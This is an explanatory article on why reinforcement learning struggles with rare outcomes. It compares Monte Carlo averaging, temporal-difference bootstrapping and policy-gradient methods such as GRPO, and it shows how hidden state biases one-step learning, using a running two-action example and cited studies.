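# Why reinforcement learning struggles with rare outcomes: variance, partial observability and missing counterfactuals

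## The learning problem and its three obstacles

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a web browser. From time to time it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing, but nobody shows it the right action. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play video games, steer stratospheric balloons and design circuits, and since about 2022 AI companies have used it to train language models.

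The reward often comes late, and sometimes hardly ever. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out that most decision problems take a long time to complete and seldom give immediate feedback, which makes it hard to tell luck from good decisions. This difficulty is greatest when outcomes are rare. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has to work out which actions make success more likely from 999 similar failures and a single success that may have had little to do with its actions.

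### States, returns and values

At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and it receives a reward $r_t$, which is usually zero in the cases discussed here. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. A chess position nearly has this property, because apart from castling rights and repetitions, how the pieces got there doesn't affect what can happen next.

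The agent cares about the whole stream of rewards from now on, and the return adds them up:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17 steps away (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). In tasks of fixed length, $\gamma$ can be 1.

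Returns vary from one episode to the next, so the useful quantities are expected returns. There are two of them, plus their difference:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The value $V$ of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The action value $Q$ is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The advantage is how much better that action is than the policy's average in the same state. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is always zero, so one action can have a positive advantage only if another has a negative one. Policy improvement relies on the advantage because a state can be good whatever the agent does there, so a high state value alone is no reason to prefer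 one action over another.

### A running example

Suppose the agent chooses once between actions A and B. A leads to an intermediate state M with probability 0.1, and B leads there with probability 0.2. From M, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, regardless of which action led there. Every other path ends with a reward of 0. Without discounting, the expected reward is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for A and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for B.

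So B is twice as good as A, but an agent that always takes B still gets no reward in 998 out of 1,000 episodes. The agent is not given these probabilities. It has only a record of its actions, observations and rewards.

Two variants make the task harder. In the first, the agent also collects other rewards along the way. These do not depend on its choice, and their total has a variance of 1. In the second, the rewards are the same as in the original task, but the agent cannot see whether it is in M.

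### Two ways to estimate a value

The direct way is to follow the policy to the end of the episode, note the return, and average over many episodes. This is a Monte Carlo estimate. In practice the agent keeps a running estimate and moves it a little towards each new return, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[G_t - V(s_t)]$$

The agent uses returns it has actually observed, so their average approaches the correct value over many episodes, even if the agent sees very little of its surroundings. But each return is affected by every random event between the choice and the end of the episode, and Murphy describes the resulting estimates as having very high variance. The agent also can't learn anything until the episode ends.

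The other way is to stop after one step and use the estimate that already exists for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

This is bootstrapping, and the best-known family of methods that use it is temporal-difference learning. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. After the first episode, only the last cell has a nonzero action value, which is 1. The middle cell's value becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the first cell's becomes 0.81 in the third, so the effect of the reward spreads back one cell per episode. Every episode that passes through a cell improves the estimate there, whichever path led to it, and this in turn improves the estimates for earlier cells. This sharing of data between episodes is called pooling. The weakness is that the target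 is itself an estimate, so if the value of the next state is wrong, or the agent is mistaken about which state comes next, the error also spreads backwards.

### Policy gradients, baselines and groups

An agent can also adjust its policy directly. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters (the weights of a neural network, say) and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return. Leaving out discounting, the policy gradient is

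$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The first factor sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

The term $b(s_t)$ is the baseline. Take it away and suppose that all returns lie between 10 and 11. Every update then pushes up whatever action the agent happened to take, good or bad, and learning has to rely on the good ones getting slightly harder pushes. Subtracting 10.5 removes most of that noise. It does not bias the result, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and a baseline that is the same for every action drops out of the average:

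$$\sum_a b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The usual choice is $b(s) = V(s)$, which turns the first factor into an estimate of the advantage. Methods that learn $V$ by bootstrapping while learning the policy are called actor-critic methods, where the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic.

Language models fit the same scheme. The model is the policy, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. On mathematics and coding problems the reward is often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A critic the size of the model itself roughly doubles the cost in time and memory, so many developers do without one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024, has the model make $K$ attempts at the same prompt, often about eight, and uses their mean return as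 the baseline. The group-relative advantage of attempt $i$ is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets 0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. If all eight fail, they all get zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) accurately classes the group mean as a Monte Carlo baseline, since it is a small-sample average that estimates $V$ at the prompt. The mean includes the attempt's own return, so it is not the same for every action, but this is harmless because leaving that return out only multiplies the result by $K/(K-1)$.

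GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's returns. This division lets a hard problem with a low average return still produce a sizeable update. But the standard deviation is small on very hard or very easy prompts, and Murphy notes that dividing by a small number can make the gradients unstable. A variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division. Both forms remain in use, and *Range-GRPO* (October 2026) builds on Dr. GRPO.

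With or without the division, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, and attempts can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, average about 23,000 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems. In one setup where models repaired real software, an attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong move at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, it gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible moves after it. Murphy calls the approach statistically quite inefficient because it estimates the value of the starting point but not of any intermediate step.

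### What the agent cannot see

So far we have assumed that the agent sees the full state. Often it sees only part of it, which is called partial observability. A robot in a maze may see a door that looks the same as nine others, each requiring a different turn. States that produce the same observation are called aliased. The environment may still have the Markov property, but the observations do not, because what happens next depends on which door the robot is facing, and the current observation doesn't show that.

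An agent can compensate for partial observability by treating its last few observations as the state or by carrying a summary of the past in a recurrent neural network. Ideally, it would track the probability of every possible hidden state given the whole history, but computing those probabilities and the best policy based on them is intractable in all but small problems. For language models, the difficulty depends on the task. Zhang treats reasoning without tools as fully observed, since the model's input includes the prompt and every token so far, but treats browsing the web or running programs as partially observed, since the conversation text leaves out much of what happens in the tools.

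Aliasing can also arise inside the agent. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) mentions an agent that is still learning which features of its input matter. Until it has learned them, it may treat different states as the same even when its input is enough to tell them apart.

### Finding an outcome and learning from it

An agent may fail at a rare outcome because it never encounters it, or because it encounters it but doesn't learn from it. Exploration is the problem of encountering informative outcomes in the first place. The simplest technique is to take a random action every so often, while others add a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions influenced an outcome after it has occurred. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the distinction as one between discovering useful data and incorporating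 it.

In a common test task, the agent must pick up a key that much later opens a door with a reward behind it. The agent first succeeds by luck. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that exploration is responsible for producing that first success and more like it, while credit assignment is responsible for connecting the reward to the key. They concede that experimenters mostly tell the two apart by eye, and that nobody knows what share of successes a given method needs before it starts to improve.

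*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) measured finding a reward and learning from it separately, in a task called DeepSea where only an unbroken sequence of correct moves reaches the reward. The learner was A2C, a standard actor-critic method, with 15 runs of 12,000 episodes at each sequence length. When the task took 12 moves, all 15 runs found the reward at some point, and the success rate at the end of training was 0.889. At 14 moves, 12 of the 15 runs still found it, but the final success rate was zero. Random moves complete a sequence of 14 about once in 16,000 episodes, so most of those runs probably reached the reward only a handful of times. The result is evidence that a handful of successes is too few for A2C to learn from, but it doesn't rule out that a better method could learn from them.

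Under partial observability, agents also need memory to benefit from finding the reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar and Patil, 2026), an exploration bonus led agents to the reward, but their returns rose only if they had memory. How much the bonus helped depended on the task, and it made no difference where observations arrived on a fixed schedule.

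Rare rewards make both halves of the problem harder. In the running example, an agent that picks A or B by coin flip waits about 670 episodes on average for its first reward. Exploration requires little beyond waiting in this case, since there are only two actions and the coin flip tries both. Telling B from A once rewards have begun to appear is harder, and this half of the problem matters most here.

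Three obstacles, all listed by Harutyunyan and colleagues, make this problem hard. First, averaging the returns of whole episodes takes a very large number of episodes, because successes are rare and any other randomness in the return swamps the small difference between the actions. Second, learning from intermediate predictions can need far fewer episodes, but it fails when the agent cannot see which intermediate state it is in. Third, the agent learns from each episode only what followed the action it took, not what would have followed the other action in the same circumstances.

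## The cost of averaging and the 1988 answer, bootstrapping

Suppose an event occurs with probability $p$ in each episode, and the agent estimates $p$ as the fraction of $N$ independent episodes in which it saw the event. Each episode contributes a 1 or a 0 with variance $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For rare events this number is always small, which makes it a poor yardstick. An agent that estimates 0 for an event of probability 0.001 is off by only 0.001, yet it has mistaken a rare event for an impossible one. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) therefore measures the error relative to $p$ itself. Writing $r$ for this relative standard error,

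$$r = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad N = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

At $p = 0.001$, estimating the success probability to within 10% takes about 100,000 episodes. At one in a million it takes 100 million, and *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives a figure of 10 billion for 1% precision. Since $pN$ is the expected number of successes, 10% precision requires about 100 successes, however many episodes that takes. Plain averaging cannot avoid this requirement. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), on testing safety-critical systems, proves that if the expected number of events in the sample shrinks towards zero, the relative error almost certainly exceeds any fixed tolerance below 100%.

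With too few episodes, the usual result is an estimate of exactly zero. The chance of seeing no event at all is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

which is 37% after 1,000 episodes at $p = 0.001$. *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) demonstrates this with the probability that a normally distributed number falls at least 4.5 standard deviations below its mean, about 3.4 in a million. The estimate stayed at 0 for every sample size up to 100,000. It was still poor at a million and at ten million, where the formula gives a typical error of 17%.

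An agent that has seen no event in $N$ episodes can still put a 95% upper limit of about $3/N$ on the event's probability, found by setting $(1-p)^N$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. In the running example, 1,000 episodes without a reward give a limit of 0.003, which is compatible with both A's success rate of 0.001 and B's of 0.002. Ruling out B's rate takes 1,500 unrewarded episodes, and ruling out A's takes 3,000.

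### Rarity and noise

The agent doesn't need to know either success rate precisely. It only has to find out which is higher, and for that it takes each action $n$ times and compares the average returns. Random errors in the two averages add up, so the difference has variance $(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/n$, where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a single return. A reasonable target is enough episodes for the true difference to equal two standard errors, because the agent then ranks the actions correctly about 98 times in 100:

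$$n = \frac{4\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{(0.002-0.001)^2} = \frac{4\,(0.000999+0.001996)}{0.000001} \approx 12{,}000$$

By then the agent expects 12 rewards from A and 24 from B, and chance typically moves the gap of 12 by about 6.

If we add the irrelevant rewards from the first variant of the example, whose total has a variance of 1, each variance in the formula rises by 1 and $n$ becomes about 8 million. The rare reward is as frequent as before, and the difference between the actions is still 0.001. To separate the two effects, we can assume instead that M always gives its reward, so that A and B succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The episodes needed per action are as follows.

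| Success rates of A and B | No other rewards | Other rewards with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 12,000 | 8 million |

Rarity alone multiplies the number of episodes needed by 120, and noise alone multiplies it by 9. Together they multiply it by 80,000, far more than the product of the two factors. To tell apart small success rates $p$ and $2p$, the agent needs about $12/p$ episodes without noise. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $8\sigma^2/p^2$ episodes. This second term grows as $1/p^2$ because the difference the agent has to detect shrinks with $p$ while the noise does not. Very little noise is enough for it to dominate. At $p = 0.001$, other rewards with a standard deviation of 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the reward the agent is after, double the number of episodes.

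### The same two costs in a policy gradient

Rarity affects a policy gradient, which averages the products of returns and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, in much the same way. Let $R$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $g$ be the component of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ along any one direction. Failures contribute nothing, so the mean of $Rg$ is proportional to $p$, while its root mean square is proportional to only $\sqrt p$. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use this to bound the signal-to-noise ratio of a single episode:

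$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Rg]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[R^2g^2]}} = \sqrt{p}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{success}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2 \mid \text{success}]}} \;\le\; \sqrt{p}$$

Averaging $N$ episodes raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so even getting the sign of the gradient right takes on the order of $1/p$ episodes. This bound applies early in training, while the policy that generates the episodes has hardly changed.

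An agent that picks A or B by coin flip succeeds with probability 0.0015, which gives a bound of 0.039. The actual ratio is a third of that, because one success in three follows A and moves the policy in the wrong direction. Reaching two standard errors takes 24,000 episodes, or 12,000 per action, the same count as before. Subtracting the average return of 0.0015 as a baseline lowers the variance of the gradient by only 0.15%.

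Long tasks easily produce such small probabilities. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) considers a task of $n$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $q$, where the agent gets a reward only if every step succeeds. The signal-to-noise ratio falls as $q^{n/2}$, the square root of the probability that all the steps succeed. If each of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time, all of them succeed about 27 times in a million.

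Noise in the rewards comes on top. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, add independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every reward. They prove that the gradient estimate stays correct on average, and that over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps its variance rises by at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $W^2$ is the expected value of the largest squared length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ in an episode. More episodes therefore wash the noise out, whereas a systematic error in the rewards that depends on what the agent does would stay however many it ran. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, combines rarity and noise in one bound. For a group of $G$ attempts at one prompt, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most $\sqrt G$ times the standard deviation of the true reward, divided by that of the noise. With eight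 attempts, a success rate of 0.0015 and noise of variance 1, this comes to 0.11, so the noise is at least nine times as large as the signal.

The problem can get worse as the agent improves. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed the ratio of noise to signal exactly for several families of control problems and found that it typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, in places steeply enough to make training collapse. The ratio also rises in the running example. When the agent picks B 99% of the time, it needs about 408,000 episodes to get the sign of the gradient right at two standard errors. That is 17 times as many as at the start, because the agent now learns almost entirely from the rare occasions when it tries A.

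### An experiment with rarer opportunities

In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) varied rarity directly. Their agent meets one potential partner per step, decides how much to invest in cooperating, and accepts or refuses the partner. With probability $p$ the partner is willing in principle, at one of 31 fixed levels of investment. Otherwise it never cooperates and the reward is zero. An episode ends at the first agreement, so an agent that settles for a poor partner gives up the chance of a better one. The best policy is to invest 10 units and accept only a partner that also invests 10, which gives the maximum reward of 50.

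The experiments compared two search methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, follows a policy gradient. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, computes no gradient. It draws 14 random settings of the policy's parameters, tries each for one episode, ranks them by total reward and shifts its next draws towards the best. Each method had 24 runs of 200,000 episodes at each value of $p$.

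When every partner was willing, the methods were about equally good, with median scores between 45.6 and 47.6 for their best policies. At $p = 0.1$, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO fell to 35.7 with a large neural network and to 24.9 with a small one. Many of the small-network policies had come to accept any partner. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the drop to the many updates based on zero rewards, which provide poor gradient information. PPO learned from batches of 4,000 steps, so at $p = 0.1$ a batch held about 400 meetings with willing partners instead of 4,000. Batch size made little difference in the study's search over settings, even though larger batches would contain more of these meetings.

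Their conclusion that evolution strategies are insensitive to rarity goes further than their experiment supports. They let episodes last up to $100/p$ steps, which kept the expected number of willing partners in a full-length episode at 100. CMA-ES uses only an episode's total reward, so its task barely changed, except that episodes could run ten times longer. In the running example, almost every episode fails entirely, so a generation of 14 policies would tie at zero about 98 times in 100, leaving CMA-ES nothing to rank. The experiment does show that a gradient method can do badly when empty steps dilute the useful ones, even if every episode contains plenty of opportunities.

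### Sutton's temporal differences

All the counts so far assume that an agent judges an action by how the episode ended. An agent can instead adjust its evaluation of one state towards its evaluation of the next. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this as early as 1959, but nobody had a theory of why it worked. Richard Sutton isolated the principle and proved the first results about it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988).

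His setting is prediction. The learner makes a series of predictions $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_m$ of a final outcome $z$, using adjustable weights $w$. The conventional rule moves each prediction towards the outcome, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(z - P_t)\,\nabla_w P_t$$

The temporal-difference rule, in its simplest form, replaces the outcome with the next prediction:

$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\,\nabla_w P_t$$

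If a forecaster says on Monday that Saturday has a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday says 75%, the second rule raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. When each state has its own weight and there are rewards along the way, the rule becomes the bootstrapping update from the previous section.

The two rules are the ends of a continuum. Any final error is the sum of the changes in prediction that lead up to it, $z - P_t = \sum_{k=t}^{m}(P_{k+1}-P_k)$ with $P_{m+1}$ set to $z$. Sutton used this to define a family called TD($\lambda$), in which each change also adjusts earlier predictions, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ for every step back:

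$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1}-P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w P_k$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the total change over an episode is the same as under the conventional rule, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the latest prediction is adjusted.

Sutton used a board game to show how an estimate can be a better learning target than the actual outcome. A player has learned from long experience that a certain bad position loses 90% of the time. One day the player reaches a position it has never seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and wins anyway. The conventional rule uses only the result of this game, so it associates the new position fully with winning. The temporal-difference rule uses the evaluation of the bad position, which summarizes many games, so it associates the new position with a 90% chance of losing. This is right, because the win came from luck after the bad position and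 had nothing to do with the new one. If the player had lost, the temporal-difference estimate would still have been closer, since the conventional rule would have treated the loss as certain.

He also described a case where this fails. Suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss, but always leads to a win when reached from the new position. Then the earlier games are misleading, and the temporal-difference rule can do worse than the conventional one. The Markov property fails here, and this failure becomes the central difficulty once the agent cannot see which state it is in.

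The paper's experiment used a random walk along five positions that starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability. The outcome is 0 if the walk leaves the left end and 1 if it leaves the right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven values of $\lambda$. When the learner went over each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, $\lambda = 0$ had the smallest error and $\lambda = 1$, the conventional rule, had the largest. This was surprising because the conventional rule best fits the outcomes in the training set. But fitting ten walks closely also means fitting the chance variation in them. Sutton proved that $\lambda = 0$ settles on the predictions that would be correct if the transition frequencies in the data were the true probabilities.

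With only one pass through each set, the best $\lambda$ was near 0.3. Pure one-step bootstrapping moves information about an outcome back just one position per pass, as in Murphy's corridor, so it needs repeated passes or a larger $\lambda$. Neither outcome in this walk is rare, so the experiment is evidence more about noise than about rarity.

### Pooling

How much bootstrapping saves depends on how often different paths meet. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees one version at random. A few click through to a checkout page, and a small fraction of those buy. The Monte Carlo estimate for a version is the fraction of its own visitors who bought something, which is mostly zeros. Bootstrapping splits the estimate in two:

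$$\hat V(\text{version } i) = \text{click rate of version } i \;\times\; \text{purchase rate at checkout}$$

The method must still estimate the click rate from visitors to version $i$, but clicks are fairly common. It estimates the rate of purchases, the rare event, from everyone who reached the checkout, whichever version they saw. The method is biased if visitors' readiness to buy depends on the version.

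The running example is this shop with two pages, where M is the checkout. How much variance pooling can remove depends on where in the episode it arises. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) shows that the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate is the sum of contributions from successive segments of the episode. For action B, the variance of a return is 0.001996. Whether the agent reaches M contributes 0.000016 of this, and whether a reward then follows contributes 0.00198. More than 99% of the variance therefore arises after the paths of A and B have met.

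Cheikhi and Russo turn this into an exact result. For a state $s$ and a later state $s'$, let $C(s,s')$ be the share of all visits to $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. Their inverse trajectory pooling coefficient is the average of these shares,

$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,C(s,s')$$

with weights $\mu_s(s')$ proportional to the expected number of visits to $s'$ from $s$, multiplied by the variance that a single step from $s'$ adds. The states that count most are therefore those the agent often reaches from $s$ and where much is still undecided. (An initial action can play the part of $s$, as the choice of page does in the shop.) As the amount of data grows, the mean squared error of the bootstrapped estimate, divided by that of the Monte Carlo estimate, approaches $C(s)$. A coefficient of 1 means that bootstrapping gains nothing, and a coefficient of 0.01 means that it cuts the squared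 error a hundredfold.

With equal numbers of episodes for both actions, a third of the visits to M follow A and two thirds follow B. The coefficients are 0.34 for A and 0.67 for B, a fairly modest reduction because only two actions share data. With 100 actions that each reach M a tenth of the time, the coefficient would be 0.019 and the squared error 53 times smaller. The reduction would fall short of 100 times because each action's chance of reaching M would still be estimated from its own episodes. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) covers the limiting case in which $k$ actions all lead straight to one shared state. In that case, bootstrapping divides the variance by exactly $k$.

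### Why comparisons gain most

Policy improvement depends on differences between actions, and bootstrapping estimates these better than it estimates the values themselves. In the running example the estimated difference between B and A is

$$\hat V(B) - \hat V(A) = (\hat f_B - \hat f_A)\,\hat V(M)$$

where $\hat f_A$ and $\hat f_B$ are the observed frequencies of reaching M. Both values contain the same $\hat V(M)$, so if it is too high, both are too high, and much of the error cancels. The squared error of the difference is 8.4 times smaller than with Monte Carlo, against 3 times for the value of A and 1.5 times for the value of B.

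Cheikhi and Russo measured the effect in chains of randomly connected layers, each five states wide, in which every step gave a noisy reward. From 2,000 episodes of 120 steps, bootstrapping estimated the value of a starting state with about a fifth of Monte Carlo's squared error, roughly as expected when five starting states share their data. For the difference in value between two starting states, the error was up to 100 times smaller. As they lengthened the chain, the Monte Carlo error for the difference grew in proportion because every further step added noise, while the bootstrapped error stayed flat.

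They explain this with the crossing time, which is the expected number of steps before two trajectories, one from each starting state, have visited a common state, when the trajectories are paired to make that number as small as possible. Whatever happens after the trajectories cross affects both estimates equally, so it cancels when the estimates are compared. The researchers prove that the squared error of a bootstrapped difference is at most proportional to the crossing time, while the squared error for Monte Carlo grows with the full length of the episode.

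In another of their experiments, several starting states led along separate paths that merged at step $H$ of a 20-step episode. The later the paths merged, the less bootstrapping helped, and when they met only at the end, bootstrapping and Monte Carlo gave identical estimates. An agent can also lose the gain by remembering too much. If the shop records the checkout as a separate state for each page version, the versions share no data and bootstrapping again gives the same estimates as Monte Carlo. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how an agent should decide what to forget. Their theorems also assume a finite set of states with a separate estimate for each. A neural network shares its weights among all states, so errors can spread between them.

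### What bootstrapping saves in the running example

To choose between A and B, an agent that can see M needs to know which action reaches M more often and whether M is worth reaching. It learns the first quickly. After 100 episodes per action, the expected number of visits to M is 10 from A and 20 from B, a gap of two standard errors. A single reward is enough to learn the second, because no path that misses M gives a reward. If the agent tries both actions equally often, an episode ends in a reward with probability 0.0015, so the agent has a 95% chance of at least one reward after about 2,000 episodes in total. Monte Carlo needs 24,000 episodes for similar confidence. After 2,000, B would have produced more rewards than A only about 61% of the time.

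The advantage of bootstrapping is clearest when the first reward happens to follow A, as it does one time in three. Suppose this happens at episode 670, when about 100 episodes have passed through M. A Monte Carlo learner now has one success for A and none for B, so it prefers A. A learner that bootstraps until its estimates settle gives M a value of 0.01. It assigns a tenth of this value to A and a fifth to B, so it prefers B even though the reward followed A. Here A corresponds to Sutton's new position, which was also followed by a lucky win.

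Bootstrapping can also remove noise, depending on when the noise arrives. In the variant with irrelevant rewards, suppose that these rewards come after the first step and that all paths that miss M lead to a single other state. The agent then has to detect that M is worth 0.01 more than that state, a difference ten times larger than the one between A and B, and it can use episodes from both actions. This takes about 316,000 episodes in total, compared with 16 million for Monte Carlo. If the irrelevant rewards come before M, they enter the separate averages for A and B, and the agent again needs 16 million episodes.

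None of this brings the first reward any sooner. If the estimated values of M, A and B start at zero, they stay there until M first yields a reward, because each update only moves one zero towards another. By then the agent's data may show, almost for certain, that B leads to M twice as often as A, but this gives it no basis for preferring B while M's estimated value is zero. If M gave a reward once in 100,000 visits instead of once in 100, comparing how often A and B lead to M would still take 100 episodes per action, but the wait for a 95% chance of one reward would grow from 2,000 episodes to 2 million. Shortening that wait requires making the rare event occur more often during training.

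## Why hidden state breaks bootstrapping (from 1994)

Bootstrapping saved so many episodes in the running example because the agent could see when it was in M. In the second variant it cannot. The agent picks A or B, receives the same observation O whether or not it has reached M, and then the episode ends with or without a reward. A one-step learner keeps a single value for O. Neither action brings an immediate reward, so this value becomes the estimate for both actions:

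$$\hat Q(A)=\hat Q(B)=\hat V(O)=\pi(A)\times 0.001+\pi(B)\times 0.002$$

Under an even policy, both estimates converge to 0.0015, while the correct values are 0.001 and 0.002, so more data doesn't fix the error. An actor-critic agent that relies on these estimates computes an advantage of zero for both actions, so it gets no signal to change its policy, whatever that policy is.

The estimate also depends on the policy. If the agent chooses B 10% of the time, both actions get a value of 0.0011, and if it chooses B 99% of the time, they get 0.00199. The estimated value of A nearly doubles, although A leads to a reward equally often under both policies. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the same pattern of two actions leading to look-alike states to motivate the hindsight method they proposed in 2019.

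Monte Carlo estimates avoid the bias because they average the returns after A and after B separately and never use a value for O. They still need about 24,000 episodes.

### What one-step learning converges to

In the early 1990s, researchers often applied algorithms designed for Markov problems to raw sensor readings, as if the readings were states. This sometimes worked, but there was no theory of what the algorithms would learn. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, supplied one. Let $P(s|o)$ be the share of the time that the environment is in hidden state $s$ when the agent observes $o$. The natural value of an observation is the average value of the states behind it:

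$$V(o)=\sum_s P(s|o)\,V(s)$$

They proved that one-step temporal-difference learning, applied to a fixed policy, converges to the solution of a different equation, in which $R(s)$ is the expected immediate reward:

$$V(o)=\sum_s P(s|o)\Big[R(s)+\gamma\sum_{o'}P(o'|s)\,V(o')\Big]$$

The term $V(o')$ averages over every hidden state that can produce $o'$, however the agent got there. Each step of the calculation therefore discards what the previous observation implied about the hidden state.

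In an example credited to Sutton, an agent can tell two starting positions apart. Each leads, without a reward, to a different state, but the agent can't tell those two states apart. One of them leads to a reward of 2 and the other to no reward. One-step learning gives both starting positions the same value. TD($\lambda$) with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 ranks them correctly but still gets their values wrong, while Monte Carlo gets the values right.

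Hidden state also removes a guarantee of Q-learning, which bootstraps from the best action available at the next step. In a Markov problem, Q-learning converges to the same action values however the agent explores, with few exceptions. With hidden state, the values it learns depend on how the agent behaves while learning, because that behaviour determines $P(s|o)$.

Singh and colleagues also showed that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, two states look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves it in place. The action that gives $R$ in one state gives $-R$ in the other. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that can see the state has a return of 10. An agent that always takes the same action gets −8 at best,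 and one that flips a coin gets 0 on average. Alternating between the actions gives at least 8, but this requires remembering the last action. Because the losses grow without limit as $R$ increases, they rejected the hope that performance would decline gradually as more of the state was hidden.

Later results were better than this worst case. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman showed that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Yet Loch and Singh found that Sarsa($\lambda$), a temporal-difference method that can use longer returns, often performs very well without memory.

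### The averaged decision process

One-step learning computes a correct value function for the wrong problem. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) describe this problem as an "effective" decision process that treats observations as states. Its transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the hidden states behind each observation. Monte Carlo instead uses what happens in the real environment and averages the results afterwards.

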